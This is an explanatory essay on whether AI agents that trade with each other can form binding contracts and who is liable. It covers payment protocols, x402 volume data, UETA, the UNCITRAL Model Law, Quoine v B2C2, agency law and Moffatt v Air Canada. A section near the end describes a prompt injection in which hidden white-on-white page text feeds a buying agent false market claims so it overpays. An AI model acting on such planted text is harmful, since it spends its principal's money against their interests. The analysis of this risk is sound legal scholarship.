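# Legal personhood and liability for AI agents that transact with each other

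## How AI agents trade with each other, and what the law asks

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Companies and individuals now give these agents money to spend. An agent can look for a seller, agree a price, pay, and hire another agent for part of the job. The seller may also be using an AI agent. If the goods are wrong or the money disappears, the law has to determine who bears the loss.

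Ordinary software has bought and sold things for decades by following rules that a person wrote, such as reordering when stock falls below 500. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents that take a general instruction, form a plan and enter whatever transactions the plan requires. Hadfield and Koh compare the instruction to an incomplete contract. Just as an employer cannot write down what an employee should do in every case, a designer cannot fully specify what an AI agent should aim for, so the agent may pursue something a little different from what its owner wanted. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, extend the term "AI agent" to robots, drones and agents that other agents have created, including copies. Because agents can create other agents, there can be more of them at work than anybody decided to deploy.

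A legal person is any human or entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name, and so to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company is a legal person, so a supplier can sue a manufacturer without suing its shareholders. No legal system treats an AI agent as a legal person. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a law firm's analysis that U.S. courts therefore cannot order software to pay damages. A user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legal person has to bear the responsibility.

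Attribution means that a court treats what a machine did as the act of a particular legal person. Liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to make good a loss or keep a promise. A principal is the person or company for whom an agent acts. The term comes from agency law, where an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else and under their control, as a purchasing manager does. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this legal sense, and the shared word often causes confusion. The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer puts an agent to work for its own purposes.

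### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer deploys an AI agent to buy parts, with a spending limit of $50,000. The agent finds a supplier that uses its own AI agent for sales, and the two agents agree on 10,000 parts at $4 each, for a total of $40,000. A third agent, whose owner is unknown, then offers to arrange the freight, and the manufacturer's agent pays it $5,000.

The purchase begins with discovery. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for messages between agents from different companies, each agent publishes an Agent Card. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the card as a file that gives the agent's identity, abilities, address and expected login method. The identity details can be minimal, though. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists a name, a description, a version and a set of skills among the required fields, but lists the provider's details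 and a cryptographic signature as optional. The freight agent's card could therefore omit both and still comply, even though the supplier's card might include them.

In A2A, the agents then make offers and haggle by exchanging Messages inside a Task, which is the protocol's unit of work and keeps its own history. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others, and they point out that an owner can choose an agent's bargaining preferences far more freely than an employer can choose a human negotiator's. If every owner picks a tougher agent than the last, deals that would have suited both sides may fall through.

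Once the terms are fixed, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can record the purchase in a form that payment companies can check. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs a file that lists the goods and the price. The buyer's agent accepts by signing a second file containing a hash of the first, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the terms. Contract law, not the protocol, determines whether this exchange creates a binding contract.

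The agent's signature counts for something only because the manufacturer gave it authority beforehand. A mandate is a recorded instruction that says what an AI agent may buy or sign, for how much and until when. Version 0.2 of AP2 added purchases with no human present; Google gives the example of an agent securing limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. It works like this:

1. A person at the manufacturer sees a set of limits on a screen and approves them. The screen must run on ordinary deterministic code, never on a language model.
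2. The approval produces a signed "open" mandate. It contains the agent's public key, with which others can check the agent's signatures, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the agent has found a deal, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and sends both files to the seller and the payment companies.
4. Their software compares the deal with the limits and rejects it if any limit fails.

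The agent may not present the same open mandate again after a seller accepts, so the manufacturer would have to sign separate mandates for the parts and the freight.

The payment method depends mostly on the amount. *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study that Visa commissioned and wrote with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes purchases of ordinary size, which suit cards, from payments of well under a dollar between programs. For card payments, the company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the mandate and releases a credential for that purchase. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokens that stand in for the customer's real card number, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

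The freight agent requests digital money instead. Such payments usually go through x402, a protocol that the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created in 2025. It uses the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s but left unused. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) describes the sequence. The paying agent asks a server for something, and the server returns code 402 with a price and a destination for the payment. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer pegs them to a currency such as the dollar. An intermediary called the facilitator confirms the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and within seconds the server releases what the agent requested.

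The signature comes from a wallet, software that holds the secret keys to a sum of digital money. Anyone who has the keys can spend the money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes the normal arrangement as an allowance, in which a developer loads the wallet with stablecoins and the agent spends them as it works, without needing approval for each purchase.

Agents deliver a digital service within the same exchange, and A2A calls whatever a Task produces an Artifact. Ten thousand metal parts, however, travel by lorry days later, and neither the payment nor the signatures can establish that they arrived. These systems do best at the last step, which is recording the transaction. AP2 requires one receipt for the checkout and another for the payment, each matching its mandate by hash. An x402 payment leaves a permanent entry on the ledger, with an amount, a time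 and two wallet addresses.

### What the standards prove

The AP2 project's overview lists three questions that arise when software makes a purchase: whether the user authorised it, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if the purchase was fraudulent or wrong.

AP2 is strong on authorisation. A seller that has checked both mandates can show that a particular key approved particular limits and that the deal fell within them. AP2 is weaker at showing what the user wanted, because an agent can stay inside every limit and still buy the wrong thing. It supports accountability only by supplying evidence. According to the AP2 specification, the mandates and receipts can together give a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", but the specification does not cover how anyone should use that picture to resolve a dispute. Version 0.2 also has no rule for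 passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, as would happen if the freight agent booked a lorry through a fourth agent on the manufacturer's authority.

The card networks add a layer of vetting. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent must pass a review before it gets a signing key, which it uses to sign each visit to a merchant's site, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* gives the purpose as letting merchants tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Mastercard and Google have developed a companion to AP2, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-proof log of what the user authorised. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards, has taken on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent for further work. A merchant in this system at least deals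 with a vetted agent and a card from a bank that had to identify its customer.

x402 has no such backing. It "wasn't built to answer" the question of who is responsible for a payment, writes Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but the declaration is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants make none. The address by itself reveals little, since one operator may control thousands of them. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced where the wallets on one blockchain got their money. Counted as separate wallets, it took the 112 busiest payers to account for half of all payments. Counted by the operators behind them, it took three. So tracing can work, but the names it turned up were web domains that sellers had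 advertised. A domain is a lead and not yet a defendant.

Blycha and colleagues argue most firmly that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. Their paper promotes a registration system of their own design, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but the specifications support their claim. Even Visa, which has every reason to call the problem solved, treats it as an open question who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, or when an attacker uses a hostile prompt to divert its money. Visa's list of candidates includes the user, the agent's platform, the model's developer and the merchant. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) records a related difficulty for banks,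 "significant friction" between identifying an agent and the duty to identify a human customer.

### How much of this trade exists

AI agents trade with each other less than the headlines suggest. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa's chief executive told investors in October 2026 that agentic commerce "remains very small" beside the rest of the business, though the company expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on. Mastercard has cited research estimating that agents mediate 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. That estimate would include purchases involving only one agent, such as a shopping assistant buying shoes from an ordinary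 web shop.

The best evidence on trade between programs comes from x402, because its payments are recorded on public ledgers. Most of these payments are made on the Base blockchain. The analytics firm Chainalysis, whose report Grigera Naón covers, counted more than 138 million payments there by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents.

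Payment counts are easy to inflate, however. The facilitator pays the network fee, so an operator can send money in circles at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth 44.1 million dollars. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a provably closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in a single campaign in November 2025. Another 64% of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets, and the remaining 15% reached an outside party. The researchers could only estimate that between 188,000 dollars, the sum they could trace to a service in the public catalogue, and 20.3 million dollars reflected independent demand.

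The payments ran from fleets of wallets into a few hubs and rarely back, so they didn't form a marketplace either. Ling and colleagues caution that a legitimate service that bills its customers per use would produce the same pattern.

The other counts apply different filters. Visa and Artemis removed the sham and test activity they could identify and counted 15.0 million dollars in 109.6 million payments up to April 2026. That total seems to include much of what Ling's team excluded. Hodge tried to count only payments made by AI agents. He started from 52.7 million dollars on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left 25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or between 150,000 and 1.9 million dollars, appeared to come from AI agents rather than plain scripts. His method treats a payer that always pays the same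 price as a script, so it may miss agents that do only one job.

Chainalysis is more optimistic about the trend. The median wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025, and about 90% of the active wallets it tracked receive more money within a month. Developers funding real work would produce this pattern, but so would an operator topping up many wallets to pay itself, and Ling's team found several cases of that.

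None of these datasets would likely capture the parts order. A $40,000 purchase would probably be paid by card or invoice, where outsiders can't count it, and a $5,000 freight payment would be far larger than a typical x402 transfer.

### What can go wrong, and four tests

The parts order can fail in at least four ways, and the signatures help with only one of them.

The supplier's agent might misplace the decimal point and quote 4 cents instead of 4 dollars. The bill would then be 400 dollars for goods worth 40,000. Every check would pass, because the manufacturer's limit is only a maximum and 400 dollars is well under it.

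Or the manufacturer's agent might order 15,000 parts for 60,000 dollars. If the spending limit is in an AP2 mandate, the supplier's software should reject the order. If the limit is only in the agent's private instructions, the supplier cannot see it. A wallet holding 50,000 dollars would block the payment, but it would not stop the agent from promising to pay on invoice.

The parts might be defective and wreck a machine or injure someone who never dealt with either agent. The loss could then be many times the price of the parts.

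If the freight never moves, the manufacturer has a complete record of sending 5,000 dollars to a wallet address but doesn't know whom to claim against. The freight agent is an ownerless agent, meaning that no legal person can be found behind it, because that person is hidden, is gone or never existed.

In each case, someone may well owe money under some legal rule. Whether that rule is effective depends on the answers to four further questions.

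1. *Identification.* Can the claimant identify a legal person behind the agent?
2. *Attribution.* Can the claimant get a court to treat the agent's act as that person's act?
3. *Assets.* Can the claimant reach enough of that person's property to cover the award?
4. *Behaviour.* Does the prospect of paying change how people build and deploy agents?

The supplier and the manufacturer know each other's names, so a dispute over the 4 cent price or the 60,000 dollar order depends on attribution and contract law. The injured bystander may sue the right company and win, then find that it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay the award. The freight claim fails because the claimant cannot identify whom to sue, a problem that even a perfect rule of attribution would not solve.

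The behaviour test can fail even where a claimant could pass the other three. A manufacturer that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to set tighter limits and put them where sellers can check them. But most x402 payments are for less than ten cents, far less than a lawsuit costs. An operator that cheats a million buyers out of a few cents each may never be sued, because no single buyer loses enough to make suing worthwhile.

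## Whether two programs can make a binding contract

When the manufacturer's buying agent and the supplier's sales agent settle on 10,000 parts at $4 each, nobody at either company has read the offer or the acceptance. The signed files can show which terms the two agents exchanged. A supplier that regrets the deal could accept all of that evidence and still argue that there is no contract. The argument goes like this:

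1. A contract needs an agreement, which usually means that one party offers terms and the other accepts them.
2. A party agrees to terms only if it has them in mind and intends them to bind it.
3. A program is not a legal person and has no mind that the law recognises, so it cannot do the agreeing itself.
4. No human at either company knew the terms when the agents settled them.
5. So neither company agreed, and there is no contract.

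Contract law still requires agreement, and it treats software as a tool without a will of its own. It does not assume that a human was watching when the programs dealt with each other. However, courts and legislatures do not require a party to have the terms in mind to be bound by them.

Courts rejected the idea that a contract between humans depends on what each party privately intended long before they had to consider software. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed a paper selling his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to take him seriously. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay use the case to argue that legal intent has never depended on what someone was actually thinking. They call intent functional because courts use it to separate the promises they will enforce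 from the ones they won't, so that people can rely on what others appear to agree to. On this view, a company that uses an AI agent to buy things has already supplied the intent that contract law needs, and nobody has to form a new intention for each purchase.

One objection is that *Lucy v. Zehmer* protected a human being who had read the paper and believed it. If the other side is also a program, nobody believed anything at the moment of contracting, so there was no reliance to protect. The reply is that people rely on the contract later, when the supplier's staff cut metal and turn away other buyers because their records show a sale. They couldn't safely do that if every order stayed provisional until a human read it.

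That reply seems good enough when the dispute is about whether a contract exists. It helps much less when one side has made a mistake, because courts then ask whether the other side knew about the error, and whoever decided to deploy the agent months earlier could not have known about it then. Most of the difficulty in this area comes from mistakes, which the statutes barely address.

### The American statutes

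The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model statute for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, a contract may arise from "the interaction of electronic agents of the parties" even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted. An electronic agent is any program that acts without human review, so the term covers a simple reordering script as well as an AI agent. In their comments, the drafters anticipated programs that learn from experience and left it to the courts to read the definition broadly if such programs appeared.

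Section 14 also covers a human who deals with a program. Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis as *Automated transaction*, allows a contract when an individual freely does something they have reason to know will make the program complete the deal, such as clicking a "buy" button. It leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law.

A contract also has to belong to somebody, and section 9 of UETA covers that step. An electronic record counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and the acts of a person include the acts of his or her electronic agent. The drafters' example is a computer that sends out a purchase order in its owner's name whenever stock data fall within certain limits. (If an agent exceeds the limit its owner set, the outcome depends on agency law.)

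UETA only removes objections to a contract's electronic form. American sales law, for example, generally requires a written record that states a quantity before a court will enforce a sale of $500 or more. The agents' exchange meets that requirement because it is a record and states a quantity of 10,000. If the agents had left the quantity out, UETA would not make the sale enforceable.

Section 10 has three rules for changes and errors that occur when the parties exchange records. If both sides agreed to use a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can also avoid its effect, provided that the program gave no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly and takes no benefit from the deal. In all other cases,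 the parties' own contract and the general law of mistake apply. Trades between two AI agents will usually fall under this third rule, since no individual takes part.

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under its general rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Records and Signatures in Commerce*, a court may not refuse effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce just because it is electronic. Subsection (h) extends this rule to contracts that electronic agents make, if the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. E-SIGN doesn't specify how to attribute that action, so courts have to rely on other law. E-SIGN also applies in New York, which never adopted UETA.

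### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can copy into their own legislation. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, and non-deterministic ones, which may not. Its drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they didn't want to suggest that a system has a will of its own.

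Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 then determines whose steps they were, in a fixed order:

1. If the parties to the contract agreed on a procedure for attributing what the system does, that procedure applies. It might be in a contract between them or in the rules of a platform that both have joined.
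2. If they agreed on nothing, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. In either case, a party cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Suppose the supplier rents its sales agent from a software company, which runs it on its own servers. The offer is still the supplier's, because the supplier uses the agent to sell parts. For less obvious cases, the guide lists several factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. An action can be attributed to a person who did not know about it. Attribution does not establish liability, because other law determines whether that person can get out of the offer.

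Article 8 offers one exception, which appears in square brackets so that each country can choose whether to adopt it. It stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action, and the relying party knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that the other side did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude the rule. The guide applies it to programming and transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that worked as designed but still produced strange results.

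The second condition has a gap when both sides use agents. Under the guide, the court considers what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. A person reading the offer would notice a wildly wrong price, but one who had left the buying to software and wasn't looking, as the real buyer had, would not have known about the error. The drafters considered a separate rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine does the contracting, possibly by looking at how the system was designed and put into operation. They dropped it and left the matter to judges.

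No country appears to have enacted the Model Law. A note from the commission's secretariat, UNCITRAL (2026), describes the uptake of the commission's electronic commerce texts as uneven and outlines a plan to merge them, including this one, into a single text. By 2024, more than 90 countries had copied the commission's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, so a slow start may not mean that few countries will eventually adopt the newer one. For now, a company cannot rely on article 7 or article 8 in any court.

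### A price 250 times the market rate

The fullest judicial treatment of a mistake between two contracting programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one. The judges believed it was the first case in which anyone had pleaded this kind of mistake about a contract made by trading algorithms.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, continually offering to buy and sell so that other traders always had someone to deal with. Its technology chief put its share of the market making at about 98%. A program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to post Quoine's orders. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match. The program lost its price data and stopped posting orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the list of open orders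 shrank until it was nearly empty.

B2C2, another market maker, used software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. It would have stalled if there were no orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first set a very high price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally to 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

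Two of Quoine's customers were trading with ether they had borrowed from the exchange. On 19 April the exchange's software read the nearly empty list and calculated that the two might be unable to repay their loans. It then automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,092 bitcoin, although the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

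The next morning Boonen saw the trades and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this notice was never part of the agreement. So Quoine had to argue that the trades were invalid.

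Nobody on the court doubted that the programs could make contracts. The majority relied partly on a 2007 English decision about software that issued insurance policies, binding insurers who didn't yet know the policies existed. That decision drew on a 1971 case about a car park ticket machine. In the majority's view, a contract was formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though neither side knew that there would be a contract or what its terms would be.

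The remaining issue was mistake, and Singapore has two rules for a mistake that only one party makes. At common law, the contract is void, meaning that it never existed, if the mistake concerned a fundamental term and the other party actually knew about it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law, the contract can be voidable, meaning that it stands until a court sets it aside. This requires that the other party knew or ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

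The majority held that there had been no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as their makers intended, and the price was the one they had produced. The two customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. The judges compared this with *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing that they were old. A buyer who is wrong about the age of goods is still bound, even if the seller notices, unless their age was part of the bargain.

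The majority also considered what would follow if there had been a mistake about a term, which is the part of the judgment that matters most for AI agents. Because software cannot have knowledge and the companies' staff were not involved in the trades, the judges looked at what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the contract was made. This period also covers anyone running the program who learns of a problem and lets the program continue in order to profit from it. The test was whether the programmer wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and meant to take advantage of that mistake.

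Boonen had not. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely. His email showed what he realised the next morning, which was too late to count. Quoine had therefore broken its contract. The amount of damages was left for a later hearing. The trial judge had already declined to order Quoine to return the bitcoin itself, because the price of bitcoin had risen so much since the trades.

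Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, agreed that the common law rule did not fit, but he dissented because he would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet, because Boonen would have needed either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that every trade at his fallback price, in any circumstances, must be an error. Lord Mance would have considered what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was obvious, and B2C2 had given it in its own email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He didn't regard Quoine's carelessness as decisive, since a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing.

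The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, so the court should not give them one afterwards. This argument has some merit, because by the time Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, and a rule that unwinds deals too readily would upset such chains of trades. Lord Mance addressed this concern by allowing relief only where it would not harm third parties, and nobody had argued that it would. On these facts his result seems fairer, though the majority's rule is more predictable, at least while programs do what their programmers wrote.

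### When nobody programmed the price

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs. Boonen typed in the number 10, so the judges could trace the trade back to the person who chose the price and consider why he chose it. The trial judge had already warned that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

When an agent is built on a language model, there is often no person who chose the price it accepts. For example, someone at a manufacturer, the deployer, might instruct an agent to buy 10,000 parts for no more than $50,000. That instruction sets a ceiling but leaves the exact price to the agent, which might have accepted a different price the next day under the same instruction. The developer didn't choose the price either, having trained the model on enormous amounts of text without ever hearing of the manufacturer or its parts.

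Under the majority's test, the company using the agent can then nearly always keep whatever the error brought in, because nobody had this offer in mind when setting up the agent, and so nobody knew that only a mistaken party would make it. The commentators Low and Mik had complained that automated traders might become immune from the law of mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that courts could still examine what the programmer was trying to do. That reply is much weaker when nobody had any particular aim for the price.

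A deployer that tells its agent to search the web for pricing errors and buy before the seller notices would still have the intention that the majority was looking for. So would a manager who sees a suspicious order waiting and lets it go through. The manager's case gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents, since monitoring could give them guilty knowledge that they would otherwise lack. Courts treat deliberately avoiding finding out as knowledge, but that may not cover a company that leaves its agent to work unsupervised, which is the normal way to use one.

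A court could also look to the agent's own records. Before buying, an AI agent may write down that a price looks like a typing error, whereas Boonen's program produced no such notes. If a court treated that note as the deployer's knowledge, the old rule would work again. Gervais and Nay propose something similar, a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a given purpose. But an agent may not write such a note, and a deployer that fears liability has a reason to prefer agents that don't.

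Gervais and Nay also cite the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who say the law can handle actors that have no intentions of their own either by ascribing an intention to them or by holding them to an objective standard, usually reasonableness. The Singapore majority ascribed the programmer's intention to the program. Lord Mance applied the standard of a reasonable trader, which works much better for language models because it doesn't require anybody to have thought about the price. However, his approach needs an error that any trader would recognise, such as a price 250 times the market rate. A 30% discount might be a mistake or a clearance sale, and a judge who had to guess which it was would be changing the terms of people's contracts.

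### The 4-cent quote

Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts the quote with the misplaced decimal point, $400 for goods worth $40,000.

In most of the United States, this is a contract under section 14 of UETA, and under section 9 the offer is the supplier's. Section 10's rule on errors by individuals doesn't apply, because no individual made this one, and its error-checking rule probably doesn't help the supplier either. AP2's hash check wouldn't catch the error, because the supplier's agent signed the wrong price to begin with. E-SIGN has no rule on mistakes, so the general law of mistake applies. Many American courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law. It lets a party out of a contract if the party was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake is seriously damaging to that party, and either the other side had reason to know of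 it or enforcement would be unconscionable. This relief isn't available if the mistaken party bore the risk. A 99% discount is strong evidence for the supplier. The manufacturer would reply that a company that sends out an unsupervised agent takes the risk of its arithmetic errors. The supplier would probably win, but there is room for argument.

The Model Law attributes the quote to the supplier, as the user of the sales agent, even though the quote surprised the supplier. In a country that had enacted article 8, the supplier would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the quote, which would be harder if the agent had misplaced decimal points before. It would also need the judge to assess the offer as if a buyer had been looking at it. If the supplier succeeded on both points, the manufacturer could not rely on the 4-cent price.

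Under the majority's approach in Singapore, by contrast, the supplier must deliver. It has a stronger case than Quoine's customers did, because its mistake is about the price, which is a term, and its agent was not working as intended. It would still fail because nobody at the manufacturer knew about the quote before the manufacturer's agent accepted it, and nobody had set that agent up to exploit errors. If a buyer at the manufacturer had seen the quote and approved it, the contract would be void. Under Lord Mance's approach, a court could set the sale aside as long as the manufacturer had not already resold the parts.

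The two companies could avoid most of this by agreeing in advance that no order binds them if its price is more than, say, 30% away from a published index. The Model Law expressly allows such terms. Quoine's notice about aberrant values might have protected the company if the notice had been part of the contract. Regulated trading venues have their own controls for bad orders. Agents that meet for the first time on the open web usually have no such agreement, though UNCITRAL expects in its guide that more and more automated deals will happen that way.

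### Hidden text on a web page

An outsider can also cause the error on purpose. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is comparing suppliers and reads a page that contains white text on a white background, which a human visitor would not see. The agent reads false claims that rival suppliers have recalled their parts and that $4.80 is now the lowest price on the market. It orders 10,000 parts for $48,000, which is within its limit but $8,000 more than necessary.

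Two programs can form a contract under UETA and articles 5 and 7 of the Model Law. Whether that contract is enforceable depends mostly on who wrote its text.

If the supplier did, the manufacturer has a good case, although the law of mistake suits it poorly. The manufacturer's agent had the correct price, $4.80, but false information about the market, which was a reason for buying and not a term of the deal. The racehorse trainer lost on that ground, and the Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether equity goes further. Misrepresentation fits better, because a party induced to make a contract by a false statement can normally cancel it. A court that treats the agent's acceptance as the manufacturer's own could hardly ignore the lie that produced it, though the supplier might object that no human read the statement and that nobody can deceive a program. Article 8 would also help, because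 the supplier plainly knew that the manufacturer did not expect its agent to be tricked. Looking for a programmer's intention also works well here, because a person set the trap deliberately.

Suppose instead that a comparison site that earns commission on sales planted the text, and the supplier knew nothing about it. The majority in Singapore considered almost exactly this situation. If one person's lie leads a buyer to accept an offer from someone else who neither knew of the lie nor took part in it, the contract stands. Article 8 would probably give the same result, because a price of $4.80 is not odd enough to put an honest supplier on notice. Lord Mance's reasonable trader, looking at the price and the market, would see nothing wrong either. The manufacturer has to pay the $48,000 and try to recover its $8,000 from whoever runs the comparison site.

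## Whose act it is when an AI agent acts

UETA makes an electronic agent's acts the acts of its user, and article 7 of the UN's Model Law would attribute them in much the same way. Neither text has a rule for an agent that exceeds its owner's spending limit, as when the manufacturer's agent, limited to $50,000, orders 15,000 parts for $60,000. If a human purchasing manager had placed that order, a court would use agency law, the rules by which one person's acts can bind another, to decide who pays.

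### The rules for human agents

American courts usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Its definition of agency, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), requires that both sides consent and that the agent act under the principal's control. The definition also makes the relationship fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty.

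A purchasing manager has actual authority to place an order if the manager reasonably believes, from what the company has said or done, that the company wants it placed. This authority covers the steps the job normally requires as well as those the company spelled out. A manager with a $50,000 ceiling can't reasonably believe that the company wants a $60,000 order.

The company may have to pay anyway, because of apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the supplier reasonably believes that the manager may place the order, and that belief comes from something the company did, such as giving the manager the job title or paying for similar orders before. The manager's own assurances don't count. The rule protects outsiders, who can't see a company's private instructions.

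A company can also adopt an unauthorised order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It can do so openly or through conduct that makes sense only if it has agreed, such as using the parts. It has to know the important facts and take the whole order, so it couldn't keep 12,500 parts for $50,000 and reject the rest.

If none of these rules applies, the supplier can sue the manager, because anyone who contracts on another's behalf implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If the manager had only apparent authority, the contract binds the company, but the company can claim its loss from the manager for disobeying instructions. Both claims require a manager who is a legal person and has some money.

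Agency law also covers torts, which are wrongs such as negligence or fraud for which a court awards damages. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose employer has the right to control how the agent works. A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's torts, but it can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor.

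### Why a program does not qualify

Deborah DeMott, a law professor who was the Restatement's sole reporter (lead drafter), argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that none of this makes an AI agent a legal agent. Reviewing the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) quotes her description of such software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In DeMott's view, it is not the legal agent of either, however independently it works.

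DeMott reasons that agency is by definition a relationship of consent between two persons, and a program has no legal capacity to consent. An agent also owes the principal loyalty and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. The Restatement's drafters had already considered software in 2006. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes their view that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The same Restatement comment extends this to malfunctions that neither the designer nor the user anticipated.

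Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law in *Silicon Agents* (2026). According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), "AI agent" is a technological label, and the software can't assent to anything, hold property or take on a duty of loyalty. McCullagh accepts that some victims will go unpaid when an outsider hijacks an AI agent, because its developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as weak security, contributed to the risk.

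A legislature could change the legal definition of an agent, but the definition matters in practice. An AI agent can follow instructions, and its owner may control it more closely than any employer controls an employee. But it can't pay the supplier when it exceeds its authority or compensate its owner when it disobeys, and liability for both is much of what keeps a human agent honest.

Air Canada came close to arguing the opposite in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket, though it linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate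 legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies the instrument view in its simplest form.

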